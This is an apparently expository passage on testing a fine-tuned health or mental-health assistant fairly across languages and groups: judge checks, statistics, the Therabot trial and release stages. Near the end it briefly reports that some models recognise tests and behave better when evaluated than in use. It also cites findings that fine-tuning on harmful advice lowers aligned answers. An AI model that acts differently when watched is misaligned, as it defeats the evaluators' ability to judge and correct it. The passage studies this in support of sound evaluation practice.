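The guide also needs rules for awkward cases. Aziz and colleagues, who measured refusals in 23 languages, gave their LLM judge several. A reply that refuses but also provides useful content doesn't count as a refusal, and neither does a warning followed by an answer. A garbled reply, or one in the wrong language, doesn't count either unless it clearly declines. So a nonsensical reply to a harmful request in Amharic gets the same mark as working instructions. That is reasonable in a study of refusal, but a study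 of harm would need to score the two replies differently.

Before the main scoring starts, a few people from each group should score the same small batch separately and then discuss their disagreements. If two people understood "urgent" differently, the developer should rewrite the instruction. If they understood it the same way and still disagree about whether to mention faith, the developer should keep both answers rather than average them, because an average of 3 out of 5 could mean that everyone found a reply mediocre or that half loved it and half hated it.

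### Checking an LLM judge

A developer with thousands of replies in ten languages will probably want a language model to do most of the scoring. Researchers often trust such judges without checking them in the languages where they are most likely to fail. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used these judges in multilingual work. In 23, the researchers compared the judge with people or with known answers in at least one language. Eight papers had no check, and three of these used the judge on low-resource languages. In another paper, researchers built a judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, where it was least likely to fail.

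A sound check has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of replies from every language and dialect in the test, and from both the starting model and the tuned model. Include plenty of bad replies.
2. Have at least two people who know the language or dialect well score each reply separately, without seeing the judge's score.
3. Measure how often these people agree with each other, since nobody can expect the judge to match people who don't match among themselves.
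4. Compare the judge with the human scores in each group, and count each kind of error.
5. Repeat the check after any change to the judge or its instructions.

*CultureConverse* (2026), a test of assistants for East and Southeast Asia, recruited 42 people, matched them to regions and collected three human scores for each item in 1,250 dialogues. It also reports the judge's score minus the average human score, which shows whether the judge is too strict or too generous.

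Simple agreement can flatter a judge. If 90% of replies are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each side uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Aziz and colleagues had people check 600 of their judge's labels, 100 in each of six low-resource languages:

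| | Judge: refusal | Judge: not a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| People: refusal | 114 | 13 |
| People: not a refusal | 32 | 441 |

The judge was right on 114 + 441 = 555 replies, or 92.5%. People labelled 21.2% of the replies refusals and the judge labelled 24.3% refusals, so chance agreement is 0.212 × 0.243 + 0.788 × 0.757 ≈ 0.648. Kappa is therefore (0.925 − 0.648)/(1 − 0.648) ≈ 0.787, which is good. But in 32 of its 45 errors, the judge wrongly counted a reply as a refusal, so it made the models look somewhat safer than they were.

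Agreement also varied between languages, which the overall figure does not show. It was 97% in Swahili, with a kappa of 0.925, and 88% in Burmese, with a kappa of 0.630. Each language had 100 replies, so there were 3 errors in Swahili and 12 in Burmese. The annotators saw the originals beside machine translations into English. This may be enough to recognise a refusal, but it would be a poor way to judge tone.

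Changing the judge can change the result far more than these error rates suggest. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Llama refused 92.7% of harmful requests in English and 50.5% in Korean. When Aziz and colleagues used PolyGuard, a model built to detect unsafe content, the rates rose by 4.5 points in English and 45.1 in Korean, which shrank the gap from 42 points to under 2. With a third judge, Qwen3Guard, the gap was about 36 points. The human check didn't include Korean, so it doesn't show which judge was right.

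RefusEU, the European refusal dataset, gives another sign that automatic labels vary by language. Krasnodębska and colleagues kept "harmful" example replies if at least one of two safety models had flagged them. A researcher then read machine translations of 100 items per language and judged 96 of the Polish replies dangerous, but only 57 of the German ones. This review did not cover the later test scores, for which GPT-4o-mini decided whenever the two safety models disagreed.

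A model acting as judge may give different verdicts on the same content in different languages. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the highest agreement across languages on yes-or-no questions was a kappa of 0.54, using a version of kappa for more than two sets of labels. A judge can also make the same mistake in every language, so *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports accuracy as well as consistency.

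### How a judge can create a false gap

Dialects need the same checks as languages. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models, which score replies during training much as a judge does during testing. They used software rules to rewrite prompts and replies in African American Language, their term for AAVE. All 17 were worse at picking the reply that people preferred when the text was in dialect, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was significant in 12. One reward model favoured refusing to reveal a partner's phone PIN when the request was in standard English, but revealing it when the request was in dialect.

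The direction of the bias is less certain. All 17 reward models scored standard English higher than the software's version of the dialect. But on pairs of texts written by people, 11 of the 17 scored the dialect higher, though two of those differences weren't significant. Some of the bias in the first comparison may therefore be a reaction to unnatural writing. The second comparison also has a weakness, because the texts were mostly tweets, which the researchers scored without any prompt. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) also found that every reward model it tested favoured the dialect on some tasks and standard English on others, so a developer can't fix the bias by adding the same number of points to every dialect score.

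An invented example shows what such a bias does to a test. Suppose careful human scoring has established how many of the health assistant's replies are really good, and how often an LLM judge passes good and bad ones:

| | Replies that are really good | Good replies the judge passes | Bad replies the judge passes | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 80% | 95% | 10% | 78% |
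| Dialect, harsh judge | 80% | 80% | 10% | 66% |
| Dialect, lenient judge | 65% | 95% | 50% | 79% |

In standard English the judge's pass rate is 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 10% = 78%. The harsh judge rejects more of the good replies in dialect conversations, so its pass rate there is 0.80 × 80% + 0.20 × 10% = 66%. This produces a 12-point gap even though the model treats both groups equally well. The lenient judge passes so many bad replies in dialect conversations that its pass rates show no gap, although the share of good replies there is 15 points lower.

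If the developer knows the judge's error rates for each group, the real rate follows from

real rate = (judge's pass rate − bad replies passed)/(good replies passed − bad replies passed).

For the harsh judge, this gives the correct rate, (66 − 10)/(80 − 10) = 80%. If the developer used the standard English error rates for everyone, the dialect result would be (66 − 10)/(95 − 10) ≈ 66%, and the false gap would grow from 12 points to about 14.

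Fine-tuning can create a false gap in scores between groups of users. Suppose the starting model answers everyone in standard English, while the tuned model answers people in their own dialect. A judge that marks the dialect down will score the tuned model lower for those users, even if the advice is just as good and they prefer the new replies. Hiding the user's wording from the judge wouldn't help, because the dialect is now in the reply. The developer should have speakers of the dialect score a sample of replies from both models before concluding that training made the model worse for them.

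## How many people and conversations does a test need?

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a health assistant handles emergencies as well for older users as for younger ones. Volunteers from both groups act out an emergency, and a conversation passes if the assistant tells the volunteer to get urgent help. The true pass rates, which the developer doesn't know, are 90% for younger users and 80% for older ones.

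If each group has n people who hold one conversation each, the observed gap varies from test to test with a standard error of

SE = √[(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2)/n] = √(0.25/n).

A test at the 5% level counts a gap as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens by chance 5% of the time when the groups don't differ. The developer also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For that, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting 0.10 = 2.80 × SE gives

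n = 2.80² × 0.25/0.10² = 196 people per group.

Smaller gaps need far more people. To detect 90% against 85%, the developer would need about 680 per group.

With only 40 people per group, the test would detect the 10-point gap about 24% of the time. Any gap it did detect would be exaggerated, because only an observed gap of more than 15 points would be significant. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports a similar difference between a small test and a larger one. In a small preliminary run, fine-tuning a model on harmful medical advice reduced its share of aligned answers to questions about self-interest by about 18 points. With a new, larger set of questions, the drop was 12 points.

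### Several conversations with each person

To save on recruitment, the developer might ask each volunteer to act out five emergencies. But conversations with the same person tend to turn out alike. Someone who always buries the main symptom in a long story may get bad advice every time. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this similarity. It is 0 if one person's results are no more alike than different people's, and 1 if they are always the same. The guide *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the usual correction for m conversations per person:

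design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

If each person has five conversations and the correlation is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The developer needs 196 × 2.2 ≈ 431 conversations per group, which rounds up to 87 people and 435 conversations.

The same 435 conversations are worth much less if they come from fewer people:

| People per group | Conversations each | Design effect | Equivalent independent conversations |
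|---|---|---|---|
| 435 | 1 | 1.0 | 435 |
| 87 | 5 | 2.2 | 198 |
| 29 | 15 | 5.2 | 84 |
| 5 | 87 | 26.8 | 16 |

Five people could talk to the assistant for a year and still provide the equivalent of only 17 independent conversations (5/0.3). The developer would learn a lot about those five but little about older people. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) warns of the same problem in speech tests with few speakers per group. By the same calculation, the roughly 40 people per group in *Lost in Simulation*, with four tasks each, provided the equivalent of about 84 independent tasks.

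The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, which the developer can replace with an estimate from a pilot study. The developer would need 55 people per group if the correlation were 0.1, and about 118 if it were 0.5.

Test questions can be clustered too. If all the volunteers act out the same ten emergencies, the result depends heavily on those ten. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated the standard error for a reading test with several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages made it three times as large.

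### Testing a change in the gap

So far the developer has tested only the tuned model. Measuring a change in the gap also needs results from the starting model. That makes four cells, one for each group with each model, and random variation in all four affects the estimate. Detecting a 10-point change in the gap therefore takes about 392 independent conversations per cell, about twice the 196 needed to detect a 10-point gap. The total rises from 392 conversations across two cells to 1,568 across four.

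This assumes the two models have similar pass rates. Rates nearer 50% vary more by chance, so if the starting model passes 70% of the time in both groups, each cell needs about 525.

The developer can reduce these numbers with a paired comparison, sending the same messages to both models. In one of Miller's examples, where the two models' scores correlate at 0.5, pairing cuts the variance by a third.

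Repeating each question also helps. In another of Miller's examples, two answers per question instead of one cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of answers could cut it by more than two thirds, and reducing it further would take new questions. Using a better model to score the answers may not help much, because in Kaplan's tests the scoring model accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability.

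### When a test finds no failures

Some failures are so serious that the developer wants to know whether they happen at all. Suppose the assistant never tells anyone to ignore chest pain in 300 independent conversations about it. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the test can't rule out a rate of about 1%. In an app that handles 10,000 such conversations a month, the assistant would tell people to ignore chest pain 100 times a month at that rate.

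*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing harm from medical treatments, describes the rule of three. After n trials with no failures, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 conversations without a failure.

These conversations also have to be independent. If the 300 came from 60 people with five each, and the design effect were again 2.2, they would provide as much information as about 136 independent conversations, and the limit would rise to 2.2%.

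### Too many combinations

The developer probably cares about more than age. With three age groups, four levels of education, ten languages and eight contexts, there are 3 × 4 × 10 × 8 = 960 combinations. At 435 conversations per combination, a full test would take 417,600 conversations.

Existing datasets also shrink just as quickly when they are divided into subgroups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of 5,000 diabetes patients that included 2,689 women. Of these women, 620 were over 80, and only six of those were Hispanic. A later study of clinical AI, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), had adequate power for 75% of groups defined by one characteristic, 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined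 by three.

Software testers have a partial solution called pairwise coverage, which means choosing a set of tests in which every pair of values appears at least once. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, describes a program that has to run on 72 combinations of operating system, browser, processor and so on, and shows that ten tests cover every pair.

The health assistant needs at least 80 cells, because each cell contains only one pair of language and context and there are 10 × 8 = 80 pairs. The other characteristics can vary within those 80 cells, so that older users, for instance, appear with every language and every context.

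But this design can miss failures that depend on three factors at once. Suppose the assistant fails only when an older person, writing in Hausa, mentions a symptom late in the conversation. There are 3 × 10 × 8 = 240 combinations of age, language and context, and 80 cells cover at most 80 of them. Covering every combination of values for every set of three factors would take at least 320 cells. NIST warns that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% or more of a system's bugs. In one NASA database program, 67% of failures depended on only one value each, and testing every pair would have caught 93%. Those figures come from ordinary software. *TestifAI* (2026), which applies these methods to neural networks, notes that the methods assume most failures involve only a few factors, and nobody has established this for conversations.

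A language model may also pass once and fail the next time in the same cell. If it fails 20% of the time, a single conversation will miss the fault four times out of five. Fourteen independent conversations give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, so the 80 cells would need 1,120 conversations. Fourteen per cell is still too few to measure each cell's pass rate. But each age group would have about 370 conversations, which may be enough to compare age groups overall if the conversations come from enough people.

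### Hundreds of comparisons

The more groups a developer compares, the more gaps will appear by chance. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, an audit of GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. They estimated how likely each chatbot was to respond in each of seven ways, such as giving advice or asking a follow-up question, to users in each of five states, such as distress or seeking help. This gave 35 probabilities per group of users. They then compared 21 pairs of groups, which differed in age, gender, psychological risk, attachment to the chatbot or what they talked about.

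That made 21 × 35 = 735 comparisons. The researchers excluded any with fewer than 20 relevant turns in either group, which left 518. This rule depended only on the amount of data, so it couldn't favour striking results. If no real differences existed, about 26 of the 518 tests would still be significant at the 5% level.

They used two corrections. The milder one controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

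p_k ≤ 0.05 × k/518,

where k is its position in the list. It accepts that result and all those before it. The first p-value has to be below about 0.0001 if it is to pass alone, and the twelfth below about 0.0012 if twelve are to pass. The stricter correction limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%.

Twelve differences of more than 5 percentage points passed the milder correction, and five of these passed the stricter one. All five concerned what users talked about rather than who they were. GPT-4.1 seemed to ask users with high psychological risk fewer follow-up questions when the cause of their distress was external, but this difference of 27 points passed only the milder correction. GPT-4.1 seemed to agree with women's beliefs more often than men's, by 19 points, but this difference passed neither correction. Chu and colleagues treat all results except the five as exploratory.

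A developer can avoid much of this problem by naming a few main comparisons before the test and checking any surprising results on new users. For the rest, the correction for multiple comparisons has to include every comparison made, not just the interesting ones. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, does this automatically.

A model can do seriously worse with people who belong to two disadvantaged groups even if the combination causes no problem of its own. Suppose being older lowers the pass rate by 10 points and writing with many mistakes lowers it by 8. If the effects simply add up, older people who write with many mistakes will have a pass rate 18 points lower.

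*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) tested a common rule that flags a combination of characteristics if the model treats it worse than either characteristic alone. In 150 artificial datasets where effects only added up, the rule wrongly flagged an average of 66 of the 738 combinations tested. Comparing each combination with the sum of its separate effects instead reduced the average to 0.09. This method also found 84% of the real combined effects planted in the data. It was less reliable when answers were rounded to a questionnaire scale, producing at least one false flag in 20% of datasets.

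If the effects of age and writing mistakes add up, dialogues with older people and dialogues with people who make mistakes may each fix part of the problem. If the combination has an effect of its own, the corpus probably needs dialogues with older people who make such mistakes.

### An overall rate that reflects the real users

Volunteers rarely match the people who will use the product. Suppose the test includes 300 younger people, who pass 90% of the time, and 100 older people, who pass 80% of the time. The raw average is 87.5%. If half the assistant's real users are older, the developer should weight the groups accordingly:

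0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 80% = 85%.

Petrova and colleagues used census figures as the weights for post-stratification in HUMAINE, but a developer should weight by the product's expected users, who may differ a lot from the general population.

Weighting can't correct for differences between the volunteers from a group and the rest of that group. If the older volunteers came from an online panel, they may be more used to computers than most older users, and counting them more heavily won't change that. According to *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025), the choice of characteristics to weight by matters more than the choice of statistical model.

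A bigger sample doesn't correct for biased selection, such as reviewing mainly conversations that led to complaints. Kawano, Li and Parker demonstrated this with PRISM ratings in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026). They drew samples in which replies that the participant had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others. The error in average satisfaction persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. They recommend drawing conversations at random with known probabilities.

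### Borrowing information from other groups

Suppose the test includes only 20 older Amharic speakers, and the assistant passes with 12 of them, or 60%, compared with 85% overall. The assistant may really be that much worse for this group, or the gap may be due to chance.

Partial pooling moves a small group's estimate towards the overall rate. Kawano and colleagues use a standard formula for the weight on the group's own result:

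weight = σ²/(σ² + d),

where σ is the standard deviation of true pass rates between groups and d is the sampling variance of the group's own result. If σ is 5 points, then σ² = 0.0025. For this group, d = 0.6 × 0.4/20 = 0.012. The weight is 0.0025/0.0145 ≈ 0.17, and the pooled estimate is

0.17 × 60% + 0.83 × 85% ≈ 81%.

With 200 people and the same 60% pass rate, the weight would be about 0.68 and the estimate 68%.

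Pooling guards against treating the unluckiest group as the worst served. If the true rate were 85%, a group of 20 would do this badly only about 0.6% of the time, but among 100 such groups, there would be about a 45% chance that at least one did.

However, pooling can also hide a real failure. With a between-group standard deviation of 5 points, a group 25 points below average should almost never occur, so the formula treats most of the shortfall as chance. If the assistant can't understand how these users describe chest pain, the pooled estimate of 81% is far too high. The warning sign here is that the ordinary 95% interval for 12 passes out of 20, about 39% to 78%, excludes that estimate.

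Simulated clinical trials show the same trade-off. In *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024), pooled estimates were more accurate on average, but more biased for the groups that really did differ. Herlihy and colleagues refine pooling by also using results from related groups, such as others of the same age. For the Amharic speakers, this would use results from older speakers of other languages and from younger Amharic speakers, which should help unless the problem is specific to older Amharic speakers.

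The developer should publish the raw rate, the pooled rate, the interval and the number of people side by side. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating a group as "unresolved" if it is too small for a firm conclusion. In its simulations, a 15-point gap was detected in about 9% of runs with five people in the group and 95% with 120. For a group like the Amharic speakers, the developer can recruit more people, or read the eight failed conversations and look for a common cause.

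A small group's failures can have little effect on the overall rate, even a well-weighted one, so the developer should also report the worst group's rate. But the lowest of many noisy results is usually below that group's true rate. If 20 groups of 20 people all had a true pass rate of 85%, the worst would typically score about 70%. A fresh sample from the worst group gives a fairer estimate, because the developer didn't use those results to choose the group.

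### Training the model again

All these calculations treat the tuned model as fixed, but training involves chance, and a second run on the same corpus can produce a model that behaves differently. The random seed, a number the developer sets before training, determines things like the order of the examples.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks trying to improve their data. They then trained one version three times, changing only the random seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change they had made to the data or training method. The usual error margin for a 1,000-question test, about 3.4 points either way, does not include variation between training runs, because it accounts only for the choice of questions.

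With a standard deviation of 4.4 points between runs, they calculated how many seeds each version would need for 90% power to detect a difference Δ:

n = 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × 4.4/Δ]².

Detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs of each version, and detecting one of 3.2 points would take about 40. Neither was feasible. These run counts could be well off, because a standard deviation estimated from three runs is only a rough guess.

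Safety results can vary as much. For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned small models on harmless general instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, the tuned model complied with 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. Kaplan saw much less variation between two models trained entirely on harmful medical advice with different seeds, which scored 12.1 and 12.4 points below the comparison model. Few researchers check how much results vary between seeds because, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out, training a large model several times is expensive.

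Whether a developer needs several training runs depends on the claim. A large test of the one model users will meet is enough to describe how that model behaves. A claim that the corpus widens the gap between younger and older users is about training in general, so it needs several runs. Suppose the corpus widens the gap by 10, 4, 13, 7 and 11 points in five runs. The average is 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 13. If the developer releases whichever run did best on the test, that score will probably overstate how well the model performs, so the model needs a new test.

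Changing the seed doesn't show how different dialogues would have changed the result. With 500 dialogues from five writers, the developer could train five more models, each leaving out one writer's work. If the gap shrinks a lot when one writer is missing, the result depends on that person's style. The differences between these models probably understate the variation new writers would bring, since any two of the training sets share most of their dialogues.

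### Finding no gap and showing that the gap is small

A test that finds no significant gap may have been too small. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), a content-moderation system wrongly flagged harmless items about 8 percentage points more often when their language was unknown than when they were in English. The difference wasn't significant, but the unknown-language group had only 12 harmless items, and the test's power was about 11% in a simulation.

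To show that a gap is small, the developer first has to decide how large a gap would be acceptable, say 5 points. The usual equivalence test then asks whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −5 and +5. Suppose younger users pass 90% of the time and older users 88%:

| People per group | Observed gap | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 points | −5.3 to 9.3 | The gap could be over 9 points |
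| 1,000 | 2 points | −0.3 to 4.3 | The gap is probably under 5 points |

Neither gap differs significantly from zero, but only the larger test supports a claim that the assistant treats the two groups about equally well.

This takes a lot of people. If the true pass rate is 90% in both groups, an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under 5 points requires

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × (0.09 + 0.09)/0.05² ≈ 616 independent users per group.

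With five conversations each and the same correlation as before, that becomes about 272 people. The developer should set the acceptable gap before seeing the results. For emergencies, 5 points may be too large a gap, since it allows five more failures in every hundred.

Kaplan also suggests testing the same model twice and comparing the results, as an easy check on the whole procedure. Any difference must be noise. Of 40 such comparisons on one set of questions, two gave an interval that excluded zero, as expected at the 5% level.

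Even a convincing equivalence result covers only the conditions tested. Kaplan fine-tuned a model on medical advice, 75% of it harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. When both models reasoned before answering, their self-interested behaviour differed by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval well within ±5 points. With reasoning switched off, the model trained on harmful advice did 30 points worse than the copy.

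## What must be shown before release, and checked afterwards?

Tests with volunteers, prepared messages and simulated users can reveal faults in a model, but they can't show what happens when people who are ill rely on it for weeks. Researchers at Dartmouth College have studied this kind of use with Therabot, a mental-health chatbot trained on written dialogues between therapists and patients.

### The Therabot trial

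In March 2025, *NEJM AI* published a trial of the Therabot app with 210 adults across the United States. According to a summary by Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, the researchers recruited people through advertisements on Meta's platforms and screened them for depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 people the app and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

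The table shows how far average symptom scores had fallen after eight weeks, with a separate scale for each condition. The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' improvements in units comparable to standard deviations, and 0.8 usually counts as large. The range for d covers the assessments at four and eight weeks.

| Condition | Fall with Therabot | Fall on the waiting list | Effect size (d) |
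|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 7.9 points | 4.2 points | 0.85–0.90 |
| Anxiety | 3.2 points | 1.1 points | 0.79–0.84 |
| Risk of eating disorder | 10.2 points | 3.7 points | 0.63–0.82 |

Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, reports a 51% reduction in depression symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. These figures cover only the people who used Therabot. Depression scores among people on the waiting list fell by more than half as much, so about half of the 51% reduction would probably have happened without the app.

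A waiting list is also a weak comparison. Therabot's users knew they were getting help and received daily attention, either of which might make people feel better. The Center calls for a trial with an active control, in which the other group also receives some form of help, and for a comparison with in-person therapy. The trial didn't assign anyone to a therapist, although Nicholas Jacobson, its senior author, called the results comparable to outpatient therapy.

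The trial tested Therabot together with staff who were ready to intervene, so nobody knows how its users would have fared without them. A person monitored every interaction, according to Information for Practice's *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape*. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, including some that gave medical advice. Users sent about 260 messages each, so there was roughly one correction for every 2,000 messages. If each correction concerned a different person, one user in eight needed one.

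### Whom do the results cover?

The trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis. Dartmouth's announcement describes the participants as "diagnosed", but the registration required only that they meet the criteria on three questionnaires. Almost 75% of participants were receiving no other treatment.

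The announcement and the Center's summary break the results down by condition, not by age, ethnicity, education or language. A trial of this size could hardly have compared such groups anyway. Suppose half the participants were younger and half older, with each half divided equally between the app and the waiting list. Even if we treat the three conditions as one outcome, which is generous, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two effects requires a difference of

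2.80 × √(4/52.5) ≈ 0.77 standard deviations.

That is about as large as Therabot's whole effect. If the app had helped younger people nearly three times as much as older people, the trial would still have had a one-in-five chance of failing to detect the difference. For a minority that made up a fifth of the participants, the difference would have to be about 0.97 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected.

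The accounts also differ on how Therabot was made. The published trial describes it as fine-tuned by experts and the Center mentions expert dialogues, but the registration says research assistants wrote them. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, told Valley News (2026) that the team trained its own model from scratch. These descriptions may refer to different versions or stages of the work. Anyone who wants to repeat the result with another small corpus would still need to know who wrote the dialogues and what the starting model could already do.

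The trial supports the claim that American adults who answered an advertisement, passed the screening and used Therabot under close supervision improved more over eight weeks than similar people who waited. It doesn't establish that Therabot works equally well for different groups or in other languages.

### Later trials

Most later trials are small or cover one kind of user. *GenAI-DBT* (2026) randomly assigned 45 university students, with an average age of about 20, to three versions of a mindfulness course, with 15 students per version. Three dropped out. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies of therapy chatbots, including several randomised trials that recruited only students.

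Results also depend on the comparison group. *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (ReachMD, 2026) describes a study of distressed university students in which those who used an AI platform had lower anxiety scores after 12 weeks than those in face-to-face group therapy. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a larger trial with an active control that found no benefit. Researchers gave 400 expectant and new mothers in the United States either a maternal-health chatbot or monthly children's books. All the mothers belonged to racial or ethnic minorities, and 47% were Black. After a year, depression scores were 0.23 points lower in the chatbot group than in the book group, with a 95% interval from 1.05 points lower to 0.59 higher. Therabot's users had improved by 3.7 points more than people on the waiting list.

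The maternal chatbot result shows why a developer can't rely on evidence from one chatbot and population to support another. It doesn't show that chatbots fail to help women from minorities. The maternal chatbot was a different product with a longer follow-up, and the mothers qualified because they were pregnant or had a young baby, not because they had symptoms. People with few symptoms have little room to improve. Norell, Marin Gutierrez and colleagues (2026), in *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers*, took the safer approach of running a separate pilot trial for a Spanish-language chatbot.

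Researchers can follow users for longer outside a trial. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) followed 299 adults with depression or anxiety for up to 12 months as they used a model trained on mental-health data. Such a study can reveal safety problems and show who keeps using the product. It is poor evidence that the product made people better, because many people seek help when they feel worst and would improve anyway.

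### A sequence of evidence

A developer with a small budget can't begin with a trial of hundreds of patients, and shouldn't expose patients to a model that fails cheaper tests. The sequence below starts with the tests that put nobody at risk.

| Step | What it adds | What would stop the release | Who should run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of intended users and settings | Fixes whom and what the tests must cover | Likely users include people the developer can't test | The developer, with clinicians and people from the user groups |
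| Frozen held-out test | Compares the tuned and starting models on new requests | No clear gain, or a new dangerous error | People who didn't write the corpus |
| Paired and multilingual tests | Find cues and languages that change the advice | A gap above the limit set in advance | The same testers, with fluent speakers |
| Study with real users | Shows what people ask, leave out and do with the advice | Serious harm, or worse outcomes than with existing help | Independent researchers with ethical approval |
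| Limited release | Exposes rarer failures and tests the staff's capacity | A missed emergency, or staff who respond too slowly | The developer, with a clinician who can halt it |
| Monitoring | Detects changes in the users, the model or the setting | A group's failure rate crosses its limit | A permanent team, with outside audits |

The statement might limit the health assistant to adults who write in English or Spanish and ask about symptoms or medicines in a pharmacy's app. This reduces the testing to 72 combinations of three age groups, four levels of education, two languages and three contexts, compared with 960 for ten languages and eight contexts. But an excluded group's problems can still come up when people use the product. The Therabot trial excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, and its staff still had to respond to suicidal thoughts.

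The developer freezes the held-out test by fixing its items, scoring guide and pass mark before training, and by keeping them from everyone who writes dialogues or chooses between versions. Otherwise the model may end up being trained on material close to the test. Evaluations of earlier versions of Therabot found that more than 90% of replies were consistent with good practice, which Jacobson says gave the team the confidence to go ahead with the trial. At exactly 90%, someone who received 260 replies would get about 26 that were not consistent with good practice. A score like this can justify a supervised study, but not an unsupervised release.

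In a study with real users, the best comparison depends on the claim. If the developer claims that the corpus improved the model, some participants should use the starting model in the same app. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* used a similar design to isolate the effect of generative AI. For two weeks, 81 American adults used a version of the Woebot chatbot with generative elements and 79 used a version that followed fixed rules, and neither they nor the researchers knew who had which. If the developer claims that the product is better than what people already use, a general chatbot is a fairer comparison. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* compared a therapy chatbot with both ChatGPT and a control group, but many participants dropped out, and the researchers think they would need a larger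 sample to detect smaller effects.

In a limited release, people use the product for their own reasons and without a researcher's instructions. Dartmouth researchers noticed that use of Therabot sometimes rose in the middle of the night, so a team that read alerts only in office hours would have missed some of the users' worst moments. The developer should write down in advance what would halt the release and give someone the authority to halt it, because customers and a launch date will make that decision harder once the release is under way.

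The limited release is also a check on the earlier tests. Some recent models can recognise that they are being tested, and a model that does so may behave better in the test than in use. A tuned model could inherit this ability from its starting model. Messages taken from real conversations, with the users' consent, are harder to recognise as a test than tidy invented ones. If the assistant handles 94% of emergencies correctly in tests but 80% in the limited release, it may have recognised the tests, or real users may write differently from the test messages. The developer shouldn't expand the release until someone has found the cause.

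### After a failure

If the assistant misses emergencies when older people describe them in Spanish, the developer could write more dialogues, stop offering Spanish, pass these conversations to a nurse, or withdraw the product.

Adding training data is a reasonable remedy if the corpus contains few such conversations and the failures have a recognisable cause, such as regional words for chest pain. But retraining may make the model worse for younger people or in English, so the developer has to repeat the other groups' tests too. Retesting in Spanish also requires items that nobody has seen. A developer can prepare by dividing the original pool of items into several sealed sets and opening one per attempt.

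A model can pass by luck even if each attempt uses fresh test items. If a version that hasn't improved has a 10% chance of passing a new test, the chance that at least one of five such versions passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The developer should limit the number of attempts in advance or raise the pass mark after each failure, and report the failed versions.

Restricting a product by language works better than restricting it by type of user. Software can usually detect Spanish and direct the user elsewhere, although it may miss a message that mixes Spanish with English. Age is much harder to detect, and some people will lie about it. The developer has to test whether the restriction works and what people do after being turned away. A user who is turned away after reporting chest pain should still see an emergency number in a language they can read.

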